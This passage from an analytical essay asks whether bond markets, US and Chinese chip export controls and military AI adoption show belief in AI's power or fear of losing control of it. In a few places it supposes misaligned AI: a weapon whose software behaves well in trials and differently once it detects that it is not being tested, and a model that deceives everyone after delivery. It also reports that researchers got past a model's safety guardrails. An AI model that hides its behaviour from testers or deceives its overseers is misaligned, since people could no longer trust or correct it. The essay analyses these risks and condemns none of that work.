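These numbers are suspiciously large, as Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge. Over all 30 releases they add up to 1.47 points of yearly growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. A probability cannot fall by 2.93 points unless it starts at least that high or rises again along the way. A yearly chance of 2.93% amounts to a 59% chance within 30 years, and it is hard to believe that the average bond investor of 2022 thought doom or paradise that likely. Investors may instead have become more worried or hopeful between releases, which the study would not capture, or the model may be wrong.

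### How people read the first version

The study's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and found similar falls. Its abstract said that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects on growth. Many readers took this to mean that investors did not believe in transformative AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered "No". A trade publication ran the headline *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* suggested that investors might not expect AI to raise living standards widely.

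If the study is right, investors bought enough bonds to affect prices in one of the largest markets in the world, so "unmoved" is an odd word for them. Someone who thought AI was ordinary software would have no reason to revalue a 20-year government bond when a new chatbot came out. Andrews and Farboodi have always drawn the more modest conclusion that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The July 2026 abstract no longer mentions pessimism, and the paper gives more space to explanations in which investors' growing optimism lowers yields.

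### Why good news might lower yields

The g in the Ramsey rule is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. If AI takes people's jobs and most of the gains go to the founders of private companies, the economy could grow by 4% a year while typical bond buyers expect only 0.5% for themselves. With the same ρ and θ as before, the interest rate would be 2%. Economists call markets incomplete when people can't insure themselves against such a loss, for example because they can't buy shares in the companies that will replace them.

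Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the bond manager PIMCO, gives a similar explanation, in which households that fear losing their jobs save more and buy safe assets.

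The same economist had earlier described a reason for rates to rise. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households expect their share of AI labour to depend on how rich they are when the technology arrives, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, from about 3% without it. Investors in both models believe in AI's power and need not fear a catastrophe, but they push rates up in this one and down in the other.

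AI could also lower rates by creating a savings glut. Rich households save a larger share of their money than poor ones. If AI shares make rich households richer, those households will put much of the gain into other assets, including bonds, and bond prices will rise. Caballero's model of an AI boom works this way. Yields could then fall even if bond buyers expected to become much richer themselves.

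AI may also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official budget figures. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the U.S. government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth should therefore greatly improve its finances. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion.

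Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this in other markets. If releases made an American default less likely, insurance against one should have become cheaper, but its price showed no clear pattern. Company bonds should also have lost value relative to government bonds around good news, but they did not. These checks are not conclusive, because Kung and colleagues think that better public finances would also lower expected inflation, which default insurance does not cover.

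### Open and closed models

Most of the models in these studies are closed, meaning the company keeps them on its own computers and sells access. Anyone can download an open model and run or change it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) analysed the releases of 24 closed and 23 open models. Yields on long-term bonds fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release, but rose by about as much around the typical open one. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

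The difference did not seem to depend on how good the models were, how far they lagged behind the best ones, or whether the open models were Chinese. The rise around open releases is less certain, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Andrews and Farboodi added to their own list releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, and still found falls around good news, though with less statistical support.

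If the contrast is real, it does not help separate the two beliefs. Some people consider open models especially dangerous, because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Investors who agreed would see a higher risk of extinction, and yields would rise. But open models are also cheap, and firms of all kinds can build on them. Investors who expected this to speed up growth, or to lead more firms to borrow to invest in AI, would also push yields up.

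### Why price ratios leave out catastrophe

An observer cannot find out whether investors fear a catastrophe by comparing the prices of two assets, because the comparison removes the probability that investors assign to the catastrophe.

Suppose two bonds each make a single payment in 2046, and investors believe there is a probability p that by then no payment will matter to anyone. Each bond's price is then (1 − p) times the average worth of its payment if payments still matter. The (1 − p) cancels when one price is divided by the other, as it does when a company compares investing with keeping its money. For example, investors who see no danger might pay 45 cents for an ordinary bond and 55 cents for an inflation-protected one. Investors who see a 20% chance of extinction but otherwise agree with them would pay 36 and 44 cents. The ratio of the two prices is 0.82 in both cases.

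Andrews and Farboodi use this to test whether releases changed only the probability of extreme outcomes. If so, the price ratio between ordinary and inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity would have stayed the same. Instead, ordinary bonds became relatively more expensive at longer maturities, a change that was marginally significant from nine years onwards. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about something other than extreme outcomes, perhaps long-run inflation. The test cannot show whether their beliefs about extreme outcomes also changed, because such a change would not affect the ratio.

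Bond prices therefore cannot isolate investors' fear of extinction. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date does not reflect that fear. A single price does, but it also reflects impatience, growth and uncertainty. Comparing bonds that pay on different dates captures the chance of extinction between those dates, but also the growth that investors expect between them. If 20-year rates are much higher than 10-year rates, investors may expect something dramatic in the second decade, but the gap does not show whether they expect extinction or rapid growth.

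Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that AI could make companies more profitable and still lower their share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. The company that builds transformative AI may also be privately owned, or a government may take its profits. Around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved in a consistent way.

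AI may cause extinction in the same worlds in which it would otherwise have caused a boom. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote to the specification of an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, includes this link. Suppose that a leap in AI is 10% likely, and that an AI share would pay $500 after a survivable leap and $100 without a leap. An ordinary share would pay $100 in both cases. Leaving aside discounting and attitudes to risk, the AI share is worth 1.4 times as much as the ordinary one if every leap is survivable, but only 1.21 times as much if half of all leaps end in extinction.

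Fear of extinction changes the ratio here only because it lowers the probability an investor gives to a survivable boom. An investor who thought a leap was about 5% likely and entirely safe would value the two shares in the same ratio.

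## Export controls

Unlike investors, a government can stop other people from buying, and its choice of whom to stop may show what it fears. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, usually by requiring the seller to apply for a licence. BIS then either considers each application on its merits or applies a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse.

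### Chip rules from 2022 to 2025

The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. It also required licences for goods going to supercomputers and chip factories in China. BIS said the hardware could be useful for "weapons of mass destruction, military modernization, and human rights abuses". When it tightened the rule in October 2023, BIS said it wanted to stop China from modernising its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to Chinese companies abroad, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

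Officials here feared what a hostile government would do with weapons of mass destruction, which could cause a catastrophe. None of these reasons concerns AI that nobody controls.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, known as the diffusion rule. It would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) says the rule aimed to spread AI's economic and social benefits while protecting national security and foreign policy interests. The rule also aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and give access to buyers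 who accepted safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Chip rules in 2026

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now considers applications to sell the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case. The seller must show that the sale will not delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do. An independent US laboratory must test the chips. BIS cited the need to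 maintain American "technological superiority" and secure the national security benefits of leading in AI. The government also charges a 25% tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The controls still had a large gap. Since 2009 BIS had taken the view that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model in a foreign data centre on chips that it could not import. BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026 with a new rule. Its press release said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According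 to a passage of the rule quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

The main rules since 19 November 2026 are:

- BIS considers sales of H200-class chips from the United States to China case by case.
- It presumes denial for more powerful chips going to China, and for any advanced chip going to a Chinese company's operations elsewhere.
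- Sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide a lot of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Fewer than 600 of the most powerful chips that qualify for case-by-case review would reach the threshold.
- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials think buyers there might pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt.

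The November rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", but the change is very weak evidence that anyone there expects systems far beyond human ability. Nextgov had already reported in October that the State Department was requiring the phrase in all its official communications, and the Commerce Department seems to have adopted the same house style.

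### Controls on AI models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way past the models' safety guardrails. Without the guardrails, users could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

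According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), the letter's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The letter also invoked a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as reported in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

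BIS had declined to enforce the diffusion rule's control on model weights, and the November repeal removed it. Neither measure now restricts access to any model.

### What three beliefs predict

A government might see AI as an ordinary product, a source of decisive power for whoever has it, or a danger to everyone, including its builder. Each belief suggests different export rules.

| | Ordinary product | Decisive power | Danger to everyone |
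|---|---|---|---|
| Who cannot buy? | Countries in a trade dispute | The rival, and anyone likely to supply it | Anyone who would build very capable AI without enough safeguards |
| Do domestic developers face limits? | No | No | Yes |
| Are allies exempt? | Yes | Yes, unless chips leak through them | No |
| Will the government relax controls for money or concessions? | Yes | Only if it expects to keep its lead | Only for concessions on safety |
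| Does it share safety knowledge with rivals? | If they pay | Not if that would strengthen them | Yes |

The last column describes a government that fears losing control of AI. A government that mainly feared misuse or rivals would act much more like the one in the middle column.

The next table scores these predictions against the chip rules of November 2026, giving 1 point for a correct prediction and ½ for a partly correct one.

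| | Ordinary product | Decisive power | Danger to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cannot buy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Domestic developers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Allies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Money or concessions | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3½ | 0 |

The rules mostly restrict companies by where they are headquartered, not by how carefully they build AI. American developers face no limit on the chips they can use, and the January rule protects their supply. Thailand, a US treaty ally, still needs licences, but the official reason is that chips might be diverted from there to other countries.

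The tariff is the best evidence for the view that officials see chips as ordinary goods. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, it raised $600 million. At that rate it would raise $2.4 billion a year, about 0.24% of what the United States spends on defence. Officials who expected these chips to decide a war would not allow their sale for so little revenue. They may have thought that the United States would keep its lead despite the sales, which is why the second belief gets half a point, or they may have cared more about their wider dealings with Beijing.

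The January rule also treats destinations in a way that looks more like trade policy than fear. Under it, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, although it could train the same model in either place. Chips going to Shanghai under the rule must be exported from the United States, where the government can check them and collect its tariff.

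The scores exclude safety knowledge because the chip rules do not regulate it. The June letter did affect it, since any foreign safety researchers at Anthropic lost access to the models they were assigned to make safe. A government mainly worried about losing control of AI would probably have exempted them from the start.

A score of zero does not show that officials see no danger. A government that believed in both AI's power and its danger would also want to keep chips from a rival. If it were as likely to do so as a government that believed only in AI's power, denying the chips would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The absence of limits on domestic developers is slightly more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of governments that believed in both would limit their own developers, compared with 5% of those that believed only in power. The absence of limits would then have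 a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, which is modest evidence against belief in danger.

A president can tighten chip controls without fearing catastrophe. The Trump administration tightened them in November 2026, two months after Trump called fears of human extinction a hoax. A wish to stop evasion would be enough to explain the new rule, whatever the officials who drafted it at the Treasury and the National Security Council think of the danger.

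### The case that the controls show fear

Some of the people behind the first export controls had thought seriously about catastrophic risk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a report that traces much of the work on the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. After ChatGPT came out, senior members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about artificial general intelligence. They took seriously the ideas that it was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

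This is good evidence that the officials did not regard AI as ordinary software. But as Transformer describes it, they were worried that China would develop advanced AI first. That worry reflects a belief in AI's power, and it would justify the same controls even if advanced AI were perfectly obedient. Matheny may well have feared losing control of AI too, but the controls are not evidence of that, because colleagues who feared only China had enough reason to support them.

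The attempts to control models offer a better argument. The diffusion rule made access depend partly on safety and security measures, and the June letter responded to a failure of a model's guardrails. In both cases officials paid attention to how a buyer or a system might behave. The letter also applied to citizens of friendly countries, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

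However, the letter did not bar Americans from using the models, although an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness. Anthropic's American customers lost access only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. The restriction also lasted just 18 days. The restriction is consistent with a fear that foreign spies would use the models for hacking, which might do great damage without threatening civilisation.

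A government request to another developer is better evidence of what the government believes. On 26 June, that company complied by initially releasing its newest models only to a small group of partners. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 around the same time. Such a delay costs an American company sales at home and gives competitors time to catch up, so a government that cared only about winning would be reluctant to ask for it. It might still do so to give the operators of power grids and banks time to repair their software before hackers had the same tools. The company called the arrangement a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks.

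Controls could also give the United States more time to be cautious. Suppose it would be one year ahead of China without them and two years ahead with them. A government that feared losing control of AI could spend the extra year on safety research and testing and still be one year ahead.

The argument is coherent, but a government that followed it would eventually have to use the time it gained to slow down. According to Transformer, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan aims for "global dominance" and calls for removing regulatory barriers. A defender could answer that it is too early to slow down and that a sensible government would save its lead until AI systems became more dangerous. We would then expect the government to be preparing, for example by deciding which test results would trigger a pause.

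Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that the controls have gained any time. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed because the restrictions pushed China to build cheaper, self-sufficient systems. They point out that Chinese open models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures partly reflect low prices, and the gap might have narrowed faster without controls. Even if Graylin and Rosenwasser are right, officials who thought the controls would work could have adopted them to gain time.

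### What it means to loosen the controls

If tight controls show belief in AI's power, looser ones might show that the belief has weakened. Some of Trump's advisers expect less from AI in the near future than Biden's did. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who thinks no single invention will settle the contest with China has less reason to keep all good chips from it.

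But Krishnan's colleagues still wanted to win. David Sacks, another adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. On this theory, selling chips helps America keep its power, because customers who rely on American hardware are slower to replace it and their money goes to American companies.

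The conditions in the January rule help separate these explanations. The rule caps the chips' performance and limits China to half of what American customers receive, which officials would have had no reason to do if they had come to see AI chips as ordinary goods. BIS wrote that it wanted to ensure China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States, so officials still think computing power matters but have changed their minds about how large an advantage they need or how best to keep it.

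The limits were generous, though. By May 2026, BIS had approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), although the records did not confirm any deliveries. If the 50% cap applied to all of these chips, the sellers could ship them all only if American customers had received about 1.76 million of the same products.

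Commercial pressure may explain part of the change, and an official who gives in to a powerful company has not necessarily changed his mind about AI. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for the change. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

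None of this is much evidence for or against belief in AI's danger. Sacks's theory and the Biden administration's are both about how to stay ahead. The choice between them affects how many chips China gets, but under either one the United States does not limit its own developers for fear of what they might build.

### China's choices

Beijing has refused many of the chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Beijing began to let ByteDance and Tencent import Nvidia's H200 chips under case-by-case licences, but required them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. AsiaOne reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000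 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

A government that saw chips as ordinary goods would normally let its companies buy the best ones, unless it wanted to protect a local industry, and China does want to reduce its dependence on American technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser take China's limits on chip imports as the clearest sign that it is not racing to build general AI, since a country that wanted the best models above all else would accept the better chips.

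Their conclusion depends on how soon China expects the chips to matter. Suppose that imports would give China 100 units of computing power a year. Without them, its own chipmakers would supply 50 units a year for three years and 130 a year after that, because they would have more customers and learn faster. After three years, China would have 300 units with imports and 150 without. After ten years, it would have 1,000 with imports and 1,060 without. A government that expected AI to be decisive within three years should buy the American chips, while one with a longer horizon could refuse them and still believe that AI will be enormously powerful. Washington might also cut off supplies, which is a further reason to refuse.

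Chinese policy documents are consistent with the longer horizon. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention general AI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed economic output, so the comparison expresses belief in AI's power, but not in power that is sudden and decisive.

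The import limits are poor evidence that China fears AI. They leave Chinese developers with less computing power for now, which a government afraid of losing control might also want. But China is paying for replacement chips through its national semiconductor fund, which such a government would not do. It is accepting a temporary shortage to secure its supply.

Unlike the American chip rules, China's AI rules restrict the country's own developers. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public, and more than 700 large models had completed the process by the end of 2025. These domestic limits make China look more fearful of AI than the United States, although the regulator also uses them to control what chatbots tell the public, a power the Communist Party would want over even a weak chatbot. Limits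 on training very capable models for a company's internal use would be better evidence of fear, because they would be much harder to explain as censorship.

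## Military adoption

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Even if all $800 million were spent in a single year, it would be less than 0.1% of American defence spending, so the contracts are weak evidence that the Pentagon expects AI to transform war.

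Its orders since then are better evidence. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its current AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade, and tells every part of the department to become "AI-first". Suppliers should deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows adoption, unless it is a law. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

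In practice, adoption is some way behind. The department offers AI models to its three million staff through the GenAI.mil platform. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said they got as much done in 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's Claude as in four hours on government systems. The official could not use GenAI.mil to build agents or work with AI inside an inbox.

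China has published no military AI strategy as detailed as this one, but its doctrine moves in the same direction. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. These are signs of belief in AI's power, but they don't show whether the same people think AI is dangerous.

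### How much trust each use requires

Military AI ranges from software that drafts memos to software that could launch missiles. When a model summarises reports for an office or an intelligence analyst, a mistake wastes time or misleads someone who has other sources, and people usually have a chance to catch it.

Targeting support requires more trust. Maven Smart System, a platform built largely by Palantir, combines intelligence data and helps officers find and manage targets. One project in Hegseth's strategy would use agents for work ranging from "decision support" to "kill chain execution", which covers the steps from finding a target to destroying it. A person still formally makes the decision, but an officer who has 30 seconds to approve each suggested target is mostly trusting the software.

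An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Commanders can limit the damage from a fault by restricting where the weapon flies and for how long. Nuclear command may have no such limit, because a single error could kill millions of people.

The next table gives invented chances that a military would adopt AI for each use, and the likelihood ratios that follow from them.

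| Use | Chance of adopting: both | Chance of adopting: power alone | Ratio if it adopts | Ratio if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work and intelligence analysis | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.7 |
| Targeting support | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear launch decisions | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.04 |

With these numbers, a military that handed nuclear launch decisions to AI would give strong evidence that it saw no danger in AI. Refusing to do so is almost no evidence that a military does see danger, because nearly every military would refuse. Autonomous weapons are the most useful case in practice, since a military might plausibly adopt or reject them. If an observer starts with a 40% chance that a military which believes in AI's power also believes in its danger, seeing it adopt autonomous weapons lowers that chance to about 28%.

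### Would anyone arm a system they expected to lose control of?

Some people argue that armed forces that adopt AI must believe in its power and disbelieve in its danger, because nobody gives weapons to a system they expect to lose control of. American officials have made statements consistent with this view. In September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, attributed the warning to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

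The argument has some force for autonomous weapons, but "expect" is too strong. By the usual 10% standard, a person can believe in danger and still expect to keep control. They may also fear a different system. A drone that recognises tanks cannot plan a takeover, however badly it malfunctions. A general could buy thousands of these drones and still worry about an unarmed model in a laboratory.

The danger may also come later. A commander can reasonably think that today's models are too weak to escape anyone's control but that 2030's models will not be, and so adopt AI now and plan to be more careful later. Hegseth's 30-day rule doesn't fit this plan well, because it commits the department to models that nobody has built yet. A force that expected the danger to grow would want the pace of updates to depend on each new model's test results. Still, a later secretary could quickly cancel the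 rule.

Fear of a rival can also make a military accept a risk that it takes seriously. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its users or makers intend. This compares the two risks but doesn't show how large he thinks either one is. If defeat and loss of control would be equally bad, an official who thinks slowness carries a 15% chance of defeat could write that sentence whether he thought the chance of losing control was 10% or 0.1%. Hegseth may not have had loss of control in mind at all, since a chatbot that refuses a lawful order is also imperfectly aligned. Patell and Guest note that foreign governments afraid of American AI might develop and deploy their own more recklessly to keep pace.

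Finally, the buyer may have no view on catastrophe. Procurement officers ask whether a product works more often than the alternative, and armies have always used weapons that sometimes fail. For example, an officer might have to choose between two designs for a fleet of 1,000 drones. In the first, each drone has a separate 1% chance of attacking its own side. In the second, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 share a hidden flaw that makes them do so, but only in a real war. In a war, an average of ten drones would attack their own side under either design. An officer who runs 500 trials will see about five faults with the first design and none with the second, and will probably buy the second. Loss of control would resemble the flaw in the second design, because a system that worked against its users would have reason to behave well in trials. So an officer can assess reliability carefully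 and honestly without considering the failure that most worries people who fear AI.

Such buyers' choices reveal little about what a government's leaders think. The January strategy reveals more than any single purchase because Hegseth signed it himself and chose to mention alignment.

### Rules on human judgement

Armed forces also set limits on AI, and these might show fear of it even though adoption does not. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive requires a special review for many weapons that choose their own targets, but it does not ban such weapons. Tan (2026) points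 out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that officials disagree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The directive mainly addresses law and unreliable weapons. Someone must be answerable for each use of force, and weapons should hit what their commanders intend. The original 2012 version mentioned "loss of control", but this referred to the risk that unauthorised people, such as enemy hackers, might take over a weapon.

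In the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update and gave the department 90 days, until 3 September. He asked for rules that ensure AI systems respect the chain of command.

Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of how they chose targets. The military would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

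A government would want every one of these safeguards whether it feared losing control of AI or only feared a drone attacking the wrong lorry. The draft's testing standard fits the second fear better, because it concerns whether a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemy forces. Someone worried about loss of control would also test the weapon itself as a possible adversary, for example by checking whether its software behaves differently when it detects a test. The database of unintended behaviour comes closest to serving that purpose.

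China's stated position comes closer still. At United Nations talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of any human control throughout a mission, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The inability to stop them and the unexpected learning both involve a loss of control. But a weapon seems to need all five features to count as unacceptable, and hardly any army would want one that had them. China can therefore support a ban without giving anything up. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, exempts purely military systems.

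### Testing and control

Trump's June memorandum contains the American language that comes closest to expressing a fear of losing control of AI. It requires every AI system that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is nearly a definition of alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritise research on these properties, and it called for standard testing methods by early October.

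An army that believed only in AI's power would want all this too, since a weapon that ignores its operator is useless. Another part of the memorandum shows that the White House wanted the government, rather than the supplier, to have control. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off their software during a battle. It would also slow a laboratory's response if it discovered, after delivery, that its model had been deceiving everyone. A government mainly afraid of the model might have written an exception for that case, or asked the laboratory to keep an emergency switch that officers could also use.

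The department's other conduct on testing suggests that officials do not fear AI. In the January strategy, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its independent testing office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, although the Senate committee wants that office to check autonomous weapons. The proposed cut is better evidence of how much officials value the safeguard than a definition in a memorandum is. However, the cut may have been a general attack on bureaucracy, made without AI in mind, so it is only modest evidence that officials see no danger in AI.

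### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no legal force and included no way for either side to check on the other.

The American rules behind it have since weakened. A framework accompanying Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's, along with "associated guidance". Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex it calls for may cover them. The Senate committee's draft would restore a firm rule by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

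The statement addresses fears of error and escalation. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that, in a crisis, national security experts forgive an accident caused by an AI system less readily than one caused by a person. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. Two nuclear powers therefore have good reason to promise each other that people remain in charge, even if both regard AI as nothing worse than buggy software. Leaders also have a reason unrelated to technology, since they do not like to share launch authority with anyone.

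The presidents gave up very little by making this promise, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide. The promise also doesn't address the risk that officers will trust a faulty AI warning system, since a president who ordered a launch on their advice would still have made the decision. The Senate draft also leaves a gap, because it would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

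### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Laboratories can set their own limits through contracts. Anthropic's models were already deeply embedded in military systems when the company insisted that the Pentagon not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be able to use software for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth's January strategy had already required similar wording in every AI contract.

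When talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials more often apply to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The department acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

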